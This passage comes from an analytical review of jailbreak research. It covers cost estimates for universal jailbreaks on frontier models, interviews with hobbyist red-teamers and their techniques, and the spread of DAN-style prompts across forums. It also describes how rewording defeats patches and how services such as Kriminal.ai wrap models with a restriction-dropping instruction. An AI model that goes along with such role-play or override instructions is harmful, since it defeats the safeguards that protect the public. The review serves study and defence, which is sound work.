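These rates are per variant, and each variant may have taken dozens of attempts to test. A variant that was universal in several domains counts once. The red-teamer's pool was half the size, so the raw counts understate the red-teamer's advantage. Per variant, the red-teamer succeeded 12 times as often as random search on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

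This is a large effect, but it looks smaller when measured by the number of variants an attacker has to try. Someone drawing random variants would have an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak after 11 variants on Grok 4.5 and after 39 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but would usually need only one or two from the red-teamer's list. On these two models, then, the expertise typically saved about ten to forty variants, which would help a person typing each one by hand a great deal but make very little difference to someone using a script.

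The 385 variants also represent fewer than 385 separate discoveries. The red-teamer added the same proven devices to many strategies, so many of the variants share their most important parts.

### Knowing which known method to try

The red-teamer's skill in this test lay in choosing among existing building blocks rather than inventing new ones, and Timm and colleagues could check those choices against the random pool. For each block, they took the success rate of the random variants that included it and subtracted the rate of those that didn't. The five blocks that the red-teamer favoured most, relative to chance, all raised the success rate, while five that the red-teamer left out had almost no effect or lowered it.

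An attacker without this experience could gain some of it by recording which methods work. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing among 70 known methods based on their past results, rather than at random, produced average success rates as high as 97% across 15 open-weight models.

An attacker needs to know only one method if the target is weak enough. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged, so the attackers' whole advantage came from having seen someone else's text.

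Developers can remove the advantage of copying well-known prompts by patching their systems against them. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to do poorly for this reason, so they usually rewrote the underlying idea in new words. If they are right, someone attacking a well-maintained system needs to understand why a published prompt worked, at least well enough to rewrite it. Copying this way is harder than pasting, and it is unclear whether it should count as sharing or as skill.

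### What a universal jailbreak cost

The report puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the total FAR.AI spent running the random variants against that model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. But that attacker also has to make sure that it works reliably, and can't count ten near-copies as ten separate chances. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

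cost ≈ price per attempt × variants tried before a success × attempts per variant

In this calculation, the attacker tests each variant on 8 requests and discards it if it fails more than half. The remaining variants get a longer test of 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. A correction raises the cost when the successful variants share most of their parts.

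By this method, a universal jailbreak for one chosen domain costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found none. An attacker who skips the quick screen pays several times more, up to about $6,200 for cyber on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the formula. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* advertises a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the second method gives $206 for the same model and domain. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

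No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could not calculate a cost per success directly. They used a statistical rule of thumb that if a search finds nothing, the expected number of finds is, with 95% confidence, no more than about three. Dividing by three gives a cost of at least $14,200 per success. This minimum assumes an attacker with the same search method and toolkit. Someone with a better method might pay less, and someone without the toolkit would first have to build it.

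None of these figures includes wages. The report gives no cost per jailbreak for the red-teamer's variants, and a fair estimate would have to include some of the cost of the years spent learning what works.

### Did the expert find different weaknesses?

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the red-teamer had found new weaknesses or had exploited those already found by chance more effectively. For each pool, they ranked the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and five domains by average success rate. The rank correlation between the pools was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that expertise makes attacks on the same weak points more effective.

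The data fit this conclusion, but the design made it likely from the start. Both pools drew on the same 67 parts and faced the same requests and the same judge. The red-teamer could not introduce new ideas, so an entirely new weakness was unlikely to appear. Some domains are also harder for any attacker because of the filters around the model. Filters stopped more than 80% of the researchers' plain biology requests from reaching Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A shared obstacle this large will push two sets of results towards the same ranking, whatever the attackers know.

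The one visible difference was that most of the universal jailbreaks from the random pool worked in a single domain, while the red-teamer's more often worked in three or more. The red-teamer's preferred additions seem to be useful in general, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding about templates that are strong across models.

A more serious limitation is that the "random" search relied on human knowledge. Timm and colleagues collected most of the building blocks from published research, code repositories, forums and chat groups, where other people had already found that they worked. The random pool therefore measures how well random search works when it starts mostly from techniques people have already discovered. The nearest comparison for an attacker without those techniques is the baseline test, in which the researchers sent each plain request ten times. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer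 at least once to 15 of the 360 requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one. Grok 4.5's worst domain was radiological and nuclear, where it gave harmful answers to 7 of 72 requests, whereas a universal jailbreak has to succeed on at least 54.

This study in effect compares three levels of attacker. The first repeats a plain request, which achieves very little. The second blindly combines known techniques and breaks two of the four models within a few dozen variants. The third uses experience to choose among the techniques and breaks the same two models almost at once. Moving from the first level to the second depends entirely on other people having shared the techniques they found.

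### What the two zeros mean

Neither pool produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The two newer models seem to resist in different ways. Anthropic's filters stopped every plain request to Fable 5 before it reached the model. OpenAI's filters stopped most biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but let through most requests about chemicals, explosives and radiological or nuclear weapons. The model itself nearly always refused the ones that got through.

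None of the 1,000 random variants succeeded, so the true share of universal jailbreaks in the full space is probably below 0.3%. But the space has more than 100 million variants, so it could still contain 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The test also excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker or a program changes the prompt based on how the target responds. Both pools were fixed lists, and the red-teamer hadn't tailored the variants to any particular model. Skilled attackers normally read the reply and adjust, so the test left out a large part of what they do. The researchers excluded adaptive attacks because of their cost, and acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

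*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences and showed how much more often attacks can succeed when they adapt to the defence. Two of the defences protect AI agents from prompt injection by making the user's real instructions more prominent. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, yet adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. A low attack success rate against a fixed list had been a very poor guide to the strength of these defences, though they were research defences, weaker than the layered systems around Fable 5.

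Skilled people with enough time have also done well against commercial systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that experts had broken every system they tried, although the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. If that trend continued, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be slow to break rather than unbreakable. A red-teamer with a week and permission to adapt would be a much stronger test than a list of 500.

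Gray Swan's tracker tests newer models with attacks from public red-teaming contests. In November 2026, it gave a single attempt a 6.2% chance of jailbreaking Gemini 4 Neon on a biological weapons request. This figure can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, because an attack can work once without working on three quarters of the requests in a domain, as a universal jailbreak must.

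### People and programs on the same targets

If expertise mainly reduces the number of attempts needed, automating the attempts should make up for some lack of expertise. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in records from Crucible, a free capture-the-flag site run by the security company Dreadnode. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, most of which involved getting a model to reveal a secret or misuse a tool. The researchers classified sessions as manual or automated based on their timing, volume and content.

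People who used automation on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the choice of challenges doesn't fully explain the overall difference. On many challenges, however, only a few people used automation.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, nearly 60 times the manual average of 8, but their advantage was only 22 percentage points. It would have been much larger if every attempt had the site-wide 1.97% chance of success, because a session of 472 attempts would then almost never fail. However, success rates ranged from 28% of attempts on one challenge to 0.03% on another, and thousands of attempts may not be enough for the hardest.

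The comparison has other problems, some of which Mulla and colleagues point out. Users chose their own methods. People who solve a challenge in five minutes have no reason to write a script, so automation tends to start where manual work has failed, which makes it look less effective than it is. But people who can write a script are probably more experienced to begin with, which makes automation look better. The labels also depended partly on the number of attempts. The first round of sorting classed any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so some of the gap in volume results from how the sessions were labeled.

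Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Selection explains at least part of this difference, because the quick solutions were to the easy challenges. People who mixed manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. The researchers still recommend a mixture, with a person finding a promising approach and a program trying variations on it. The mixed group may have done worse because it included people who turned to a script after getting stuck, but the records don't directly support the recommendation.

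Nasr and colleagues also tested people and programs against some of the same defences, with more than 500 people taking part in an online contest. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario. They produced 265 successful attacks on one of the two prompt injection defences described above and 178 on the other. The automated search had beaten both defences more than 95% of the time. These results don't show whether people and programs did equally well, because the human figures are counts of successful attacks and the automated ones are success rates. The group also got credit for a scenario if a single member broke it, so the result reflects the reach of a large group more than the ability of a typical member.

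## What people who break models say about how they work

Counts of successful attacks show little about why an attacker drops one wording and tries another. To find out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models (*Summon a demon and bind it*, 2025). The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when models were much easier to break.

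The researchers first approached the people who posted most in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each person they interviewed to suggest others. The 28 interviewees included security researchers, PhD students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. All but four were men. Interviews averaged just under an hour, and the researchers asked people to share their screens and attack a model live, so the findings did not rely only on what people remembered.

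### From transcripts to 35 techniques

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology that builds a theory from the interviews instead of testing one chosen in advance. Analysis starts with the first interview, so early answers shape later questions. The researchers first labeled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts, using 265 different short labels. They then grouped the labels into 16 categories, such as motivation and community. By working out how the categories were related, they described what leads people to attack models, what they do, and which circumstances affect how they do it. Finally, they organized the categories around a central idea, which they called red teaming, although many of the 28 interviewees were hobbyists acting on their own.

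To list the techniques, the researchers reread 190 passages labelled as strategies and 134 labelled as tools, wrote down every distinct approach, and checked the list against the transcripts. They sorted 35 techniques into 12 strategies and five families.

| Family | Techniques | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 15 | Changes the form of the text, for example to code or a more formal style |
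| Rhetoric | 5 | Persuades or misdirects the model as one might a person |
| Possible worlds | 3 | Describes a setting where different rules apply |
| Fictionalizing | 7 | Uses a genre, a story or a role |
| Stratagems | 5 | Samples again, or asks the model itself for ideas |

One technique appears under two strategies, so there are 34 distinct techniques. The counts measure the variety of ideas, and one person's mention was enough to list a technique. Inie and colleagues mostly avoided saying how many people used each one, and they didn't test which worked best.

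Another team would probably have drawn some of the category boundaries differently. One author labelled 13 of the interviews alone, and one of the first three interviewees helped the researchers label the others. Inie and colleagues point out that later classifications overlap heavily with theirs. The overlap is somewhat reassuring, but many of those classifications drew on the same publicly shared prompts.

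### Guess, try, revise

Many participants described a similar cycle, which starts with a guess about what the model might do. One would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, test it, and then spend an hour or two trying variations. Another pictured the model as a diligent person with a high-school education who isn't allowed to ask questions. This participant looked for problems in each answer, worked backwards to the instructions that might have caused them, and rewrote those instructions. Refusals can also be informative, because someone who starts with a mild version of a request and asks for slightly more each time learns roughly where the model begins to refuse.

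Some participants wrote the system prompt themselves, so they knew exactly which instructions the model had and could tell whether an attack had overridden them. When a wording worked, people saved it, posted it or adapted it for the next target.

Inie and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner works out the plan while carrying it out, and each move is partly an experiment. But an experiment on a language model is only informative if the attacker changes one thing at a time and sends each version more than once, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. A few participants were systematic. One paired each attack approach on a list with each of several sensitive attributes, such as age and ethnicity, to see which combinations made the model fail. Others were happy to try things and see what worked,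 and one of them compared the available techniques to a pile of unlabelled powders and potions.

Three of the 35 techniques are just ways of trying again: regenerating the answer, starting a new conversation and changing the temperature. One participant sent the same prompt again or tried every synonymous wording they could think of. The experiments on repeated sampling and blind paraphrasing showed that methods like these sometimes succeed without any insight into the model. Most of the hobbyists estimated that each attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon, enough time for dozens of attempts.

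Participants saw the wordings they had found stop working as developers blocked attacks from week to week during the study. Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that a specific wording is unlikely to work across models but that the strategies behind it usually do. Chang and colleagues' results on templates are consistent with this.

### Practice, persistence or luck

One participant credited much of their success to snap judgments about which techniques would work, and Inie and colleagues treat such intuition as an essential skill. This intuition can be accurate. When FAR.AI compared its red-teamer's choices with randomly assembled attacks, the red-teamer's choices did better.

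Most of the 28 participants had no record to check their intuition against. They kept prompts and results in scattered notes or in their heads, and many said they ought to be more organised. People who rely on memory will probably remember their successes better than their failures. One participant, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, couldn't recall ever having failed. In early 2023 that participant may well have always succeeded eventually, but the answer leaves out how many attempts failed first. A better test of intuition would be to have attackers predict which of two prompts will work before they send either, and then count how often they are right.

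Inie also told Dolan that more senior interviewees were more likely to talk about magic and demons. Despite their experience, they apparently couldn't explain why their prompts worked. One of them defended this language as a reminder of how little anyone understands.

The problem persists with models newer than those of 2022. In *Jailbreaker*, a post from the security company SpecterOps, Gupta (2026) complains that most testers still rely heavily on intuition and struggle to tell whether a fix has worked. A model seems to behave better until a slightly different prompt causes the same failure.

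People mostly post the attacks that work, so by starting with the most active posters, Inie and colleagues were also likely to find people who had succeeded a lot. They didn't interview people who tried the same techniques for an evening and gave up, so we can't tell whether the successful people used different techniques from those who failed. The group was also close-knit. One participant said the active core was no more than a dozen people on Twitter, who swapped ideas in group chats. The researchers stopped recruiting when new interviews added little, but that would happen sooner among people who learn from one another.

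People who do this work for an employer may be different. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

### Why they do it

Most of Inie and colleagues' participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some made a game of picking something the model shouldn't say and trying to get it to say it, and one challenged friends and family to play. A former improvisational comedian enjoyed the cycle of trying something, publishing it and answering the replies. Social credit mattered too, and one participant recalled a joke post that about 100,000 people had seen.

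Others had more serious reasons. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive didn't have the technology under control. Another wanted to warn developers that some applications shouldn't be built until prompt injection has a fix. A few broke models for a living, and one hoped to be hired to do so.

These motives affect what counts as success. Professionals look for failures that a developer can fix, while hobbyists often just want the model to obey. One participant asked for a fight between two fictional characters, got a scene of them discussing their feelings instead, and liked it better. People who are having fun will also make many attempts without pay.

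Nobody in the study admitted wanting to do harm. But the researchers recruited people who published their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes, so the interviews can't show how common malicious motives are among jailbreakers in general.

### How newcomers learn

Participants in Inie and colleagues' study learned largely from each other's examples. Even someone on a professional team described starting over and building a new set of tools the way Twitter users were. Much of the knowledge was in screenshots scattered across the internet, so learning it took a lot of searching.

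Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, observed 20 beginners who had attended regional universities in South Korea, whose graduates are stereotyped as inferior to those from prestigious universities in Seoul. After a 20-minute introduction, participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce demeaning content about people like themselves. They could use general prompt templates, and most kept these open in another window and added their own experiences of discrimination. They said that prompts that had worked for other participants would have helped more.

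Participants rated 52 of their 82 attacks as successful, 16 as failed and 14 as unclear. Attacks averaged nearly seven exchanges with the model. The task was easier than getting instructions for a weapon, because participants often told the model to play a prejudiced character and it only had to stay in role.

Kim and colleagues report that participants improved markedly after their first success. Some of this improvement is guaranteed, because every attempt before a first success is a failure. Someone with a constant 63% chance of success per attack would still go from 0% before the first success to 63% after it. The participants' later attacks are better evidence of learning, because they kept the frame of a prompt that had worked and changed the role or setting. One participant used role-play in five of eight attacks, with characters ranging from an interviewer to a blind date.

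### The strain of provoking disturbing answers

Kim and colleagues also gave participants psychological questionnaires just before and just after the task. Distress and negative emotions both rose by a large amount relative to how much the changes varied between people. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against their group, and their esteem for the group fell somewhat. Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions, including a pounding heart and feelings of shame, that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and participants described a sense of agency from protecting others.

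The study had no comparison group, so it's hard to know how much of the distress came from reading insults and how much from 45 minutes of hard mental work. The questionnaires also didn't measure whether the distress lasted. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less screened group might have reacted more strongly.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming carries a risk beyond what content moderators face, because red-teamers play the attacker and help produce the disturbing material instead of reviewing what somebody else made. They cite earlier reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, as well as a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants in that experiment showed physical signs of stress when giving shocks to a learner they knew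 wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text. These results make it plausible that playing the attacker could harm red-teamers, though stress during an experiment is much less serious than lasting harm.

*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful AI content, reports that the better people were at getting harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Some found it easier to work from a prepared list of prompts because they hadn't thought of the prompts themselves. But a fixed list removes the improvising that Inie and colleagues' participants considered the core of the skill.

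Not everyone finds the work upsetting. In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people who reviewed attack transcripts generally enjoyed the task, and some asked for more. But their employer ran the survey, and people who disliked the work may have stopped early.

The precautions Kim and colleagues took are a practical model for employers. They warned applicants about the content, let participants stop at any time with full pay, watched for distress, and provided a break, a debriefing and contacts for free counselling. Anthropic's advisers recommended personal plans for limiting exposure and a support group of colleagues. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators, found that ongoing stress, negative beliefs and avoidant coping predicted symptoms of trauma and depression three months later. It recommends giving red-teamers the same protections as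 moderators, though it didn't study red-teamers.

People who automate attacks are still exposed to disturbing material if they have to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used simulations with no human participants, but its researchers had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check the output.

Jailbreakers who work alone have to protect their own mental health. A Guardian feature quoted in Lewis's *Linguistic jailbreaking of AI* describes a jailbreaker named Tagliabue, who has seen others push themselves too far and have breakdowns. He now works from Thailand, where he says the quiet keeps him grounded.

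## How working prompts spread through forums, chat groups and markets

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed learned from screenshots and group chats, but 28 interviews can't show how many prompts were in circulation or how widely each one spread. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used their system, JailbreakHub, to collect 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join through an invitation link), three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, based mostly on the labels users had given them.

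### Families of copied text

Shen and colleagues compared the text of every pair of jailbreak prompts to see which were versions of one another. They counted how many single-character changes it would take to turn one prompt into the other, converted the count into a similarity score, and linked any pair that scored above 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 groups of prompts with many links inside the group and few to the rest. The researchers call these groups "communities", a term from network analysis that here refers to clusters of texts, not people.

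The clusters are good evidence of copying. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and two texts of that length are very unlikely to match so closely by coincidence. But a jailbreak that borrows an idea and is rewritten from scratch falls into a different cluster, so there were probably fewer than 131 separate ideas.

About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, the prompts in these small clusters came from two accounts and appeared on two of the sources over 42 days. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, so those spread and the others disappear.

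Their own tests give this idea only modest support. They took five prompts from each of the eleven largest clusters and combined each prompt with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policies restricted, asking every question five times. On GPT-3.5, these widely shared prompts got an answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a sample of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters. The two groups differed more in their share of very strong prompts. Among the widely shared prompts, 27% succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the others. Someone who picked five widely shared prompts at random would have had about an 81% chance of getting at least one of these, against 49% for five from the smaller clusters.

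GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, so some of this success was not due to jailbreaking. Without a jailbreak, it answered nearly all the questions about political lobbying but only 5% of those about illegal activity. The average jailbreak raised the rate for illegal activity to 52%, and the most effective raised it to 100%.

### From chat groups to websites

The oldest large cluster contains the original "DAN" prompt, short for "do anything now", which asks ChatGPT to play a character without rules. Shen and colleagues first saw it on Reddit on January 8, 2023. Variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Most of the big clusters also started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, after an average of 23 days.

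In September 2023, websites began to supply more than three quarters of the jailbreaks collected each month. One of them, FlowGPT, accounts for 405 of the 1,405 in the whole collection. Users had started to package a prompt with a model and offer the two as a service, and the forums and chat groups became places to promote these services.

These dates show when a prompt first appeared in one of the 14 sources, and it may have circulated privately before that. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers concluded from the comments that the delay was probably deliberate, because people had asked others not to post the prompts publicly in case the developers noticed.

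Only 803 accounts posted jailbreaks, and 632 of them did so just once. At the other extreme, 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine prompts each. The most active account refined and shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. If no prompt counts twice, these 28 accounts supplied about 250 of the jailbreaks, or 18%. That is a lot for 3.5% of the accounts, but most of the collection still came from people who posted only occasionally. (One person may also have used different names on Reddit and Discord, in which case the real concentration was higher.)

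The collection shows who offered prompts but not who used them, so a prompt that nobody tried looks the same as one that thousands of people pasted into ChatGPT.

### How long a public prompt keeps working

Shen and colleagues report that one very effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days, though a prompt can stay posted after it stops working. To find out whether old prompts still worked, they ran the same tests on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates.

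| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Large clusters, average prompt | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Large clusters, most effective prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Other clusters, average prompt | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Other clusters, most effective prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

Jailbreak prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, so finding one on a website three weeks late made little difference. By November, using a well-known jailbreak made the model less likely to answer. It answered 42% of the plain questions but only 10% of the same questions inside a jailbreak. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum was inside one of the old prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it to recognise the jailbreaks' wording, whatever the request.

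Prompts from smaller clusters survived slightly better, and three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Perhaps OpenAI had trained against the prompts it saw most often. If so, a prompt's popularity, which had helped people choose what to copy in March, made it less likely to work by November.

Small changes to the text undid much of the patch. When the researchers altered 5% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 78%, and altering 10% raised it to 86%. On average, a prompt needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat its old score. People could no longer simply paste the old prompts into this model, but anyone who had the text could still use it after rewording it a few times.

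More recent numbers are harder to interpret. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord. They applied 71 alterations to each prompt and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts produced harmful content, with rates from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are for altered prompts and may understate how often the prompts work as posted, because many alterations, such as translating or encoding the text, could easily break a prompt that worked. The paper also gives rates of 11% and 17% for the prompts it scored as low and moderate risk, and doesn't reconcile them with the 2%. Only 17% of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time on both companies' models, which may be a more useful result.

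In 2026, an exact copy of an old jailbreak prompt can still work on a weakly defended model, as FAR.AI found with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but probably not on a well-maintained one. Old prompts remain easy to find. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes a forum post that has offered a free ChatGPT jailbreak since 2023.

Bitsight, the security company where Stevens works, tracked jailbreak discussions from July 2025 to July 2026 and found people moving from fixed prompts to repeatable procedures. These included ways to disguise a request, send it to several models and retry automatically after a refusal. A procedure is harder to patch than a fixed prompt. Someone who copies one benefits from another person's skill and, if it includes automatic retries, can make dozens of attempts without typing them.

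### What public collections miss

People seldom post their failures, so a public collection can't show how many attempts a good prompt took to find. The reported successes are also doubtful, because commenters on many of the posts that Shen and colleagues collected argued about whether the prompt worked.

It also lacks the prompts that people kept to themselves. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, argue that these may matter more, because developers patch their models against reported jailbreaks, and a malicious user with a working one has good reason not to report it. They built a tool for finding such prompts in logs of real conversations. Two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, together hold more than 1.5 million conversations.

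The tool first filters the log for conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software flagged the model's output as harmful. It then maps these conversations alongside 666 jailbreaks that an earlier study gathered from public sites. A researcher can pick out a group, read how a conversation developed, and compare a single message word by word with the nearest public jailbreak. A close match suggests that the user copied a known prompt, while a harmful answer with no close match may come from a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

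This is a sensible way to look for private jailbreaks, but it can't show how common they are. A prompt missing from a list of 666 may still be public somewhere else. The moderation software flags content such as hate speech, sexual material and violence, so it could easily miss a calm, helpful answer about breaking into a server. Both logs also come from free research services that allow anonymous chat, which probably attract more jailbreakers than services that require a login.

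*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations, using some of the same logs along with others. It measured vocabulary, readability, predictability and other signs of complexity in a sample of about 104,000 of its 2.2 million conversations. Jailbreaks were slightly longer than ordinary conversations and otherwise very similar. In JailbreakHub, by contrast, jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long as other prompts. One possible reason is that people post their elaborate prompts and use simpler ones in private.

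The definitions are a more likely reason. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever software scored both the user's message and the model's reply as toxic. That definition includes an exchange of insults but excludes a polite request for malware that the model answered politely, so their data are better evidence about rude conversations than about skilled attacks.

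Public collections have since become harder to assemble. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and about 141,000 in 2025, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025). Reddit banned it on December 18, 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the ban notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site, and that displaced members were already joining Discord servers. It also reported that X was about to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection in its terms of service. The new terms took effect on January 15, 2026, according to X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

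Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban reduced jailbreaking. The ban probably made copying prompts harder for casual users who would have found the forum through a search engine. Committed members already had a better source in Discord, where prompts succeeded slightly more often than those from Reddit in Gasmi and colleagues' pre-ban data. Researchers and developers lost a large public source of prompts and will have to look in places that are harder to search.

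Some of the best attacks are never posted on a forum. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards and either submitted their methods to Anthropic or developed them at the UK and US government institutes. All 28 are templates. A user inserts a request, encodes it if the method requires it, and needs no help from another model. An expert may take days to find such a method, but using it takes almost no skill, so it could spread very quickly if it leaked.

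### Jailbreaks for sale

People who couldn't find a jailbreak themselves can also buy one. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises work by Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks activity across social platforms. He says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He also says people advertise them on X, though he told IT Brew that this last point was more his impression than a finding from the data.

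Much of the evidence on prices and quality comes from the sellers. ZeroFox's June 2026 report, *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, quotes a forum user who said Telegram channels and bots sell cheap jailbreak prompts. A seller on Telegram claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but listed no prices. Another person claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions within a day of its release and gave away the whole file with an explanation. ZeroFox reported these claims without testing whether any of the jailbreaks worked.

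A prompt is hard to sell because the buyer can't judge it without seeing it, can copy it freely afterwards, and may find a week later that the model's developer has blocked it. Sellers can avoid these problems by keeping the prompt to themselves and charging for access to a model that already has it applied.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a seller who calls himself Trim. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security. In a March 13, 2026 post on a Russian-language crime forum, Trim shared a free guide to getting Claude Opus to produce malware. He said he was new there and wanted to earn trust. The guide described six techniques, listed other models to use if Claude kept refusing, and pointed readers to stolen or resold access for $4. At least one forum member replied that the methods worked.

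On June 21 Trim returned with a product that scans websites for weaknesses. It combines Claude Opus 4.8 with more than a dozen scanning tools, and Trim said the product's instructions to Claude were adapted from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor considers the leak a major escalation because attackers can now read the rules they want to get around. This is probably overstated, because a system prompt reveals little about the model's trained refusals or the filters.

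The details Maor gives show a business at an early stage, though he also calls the product "commercially marketed". Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and was looking for partners to help him make money. Maor reports no paying customers. The case does clearly show one person using free sharing as advertising, which makes it harder to separate hobbyists' sharing of prompts from the market for them.

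Kriminal.ai is an ordinary website that charges between $12.99 and $99 a month for an AI with "no filters, no guardrails". It denies being a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, but ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, examined the site's code in August 2026 and found that it is one. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* shows that the code lists xAI's Grok as the main model, with Mistral and Llama models rented through a reseller. The site also offers Claude, but the code doesn't show where it gets access. Kriminal adds an instruction to every request telling the model to drop its restrictions.

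Kriminal's customers don't have to write a jailbreak or even see one, because the operator maintains one prompt for every user. If the developer blocks the current wording, the operator can replace it once for everybody, which is more efficient than having each user copy and update their own prompt.

It is less clear how many people benefit. On its home page, Kriminal claimed more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages sent. If both figures are accurate, the average user had sent about eight messages in total, though even the cheapest paid plan allows around 200 a month. ThreatDown did not publish the wrapper's success rate on forbidden requests. ThreatDown, Cato Networks, ZeroFox and Bitsight all sell protection against the threats they describe, so they gain when the market looks large and capable. The finding about where Kriminal gets its models is more trustworthy than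 the accompanying warnings, because it rests on code that others could inspect.

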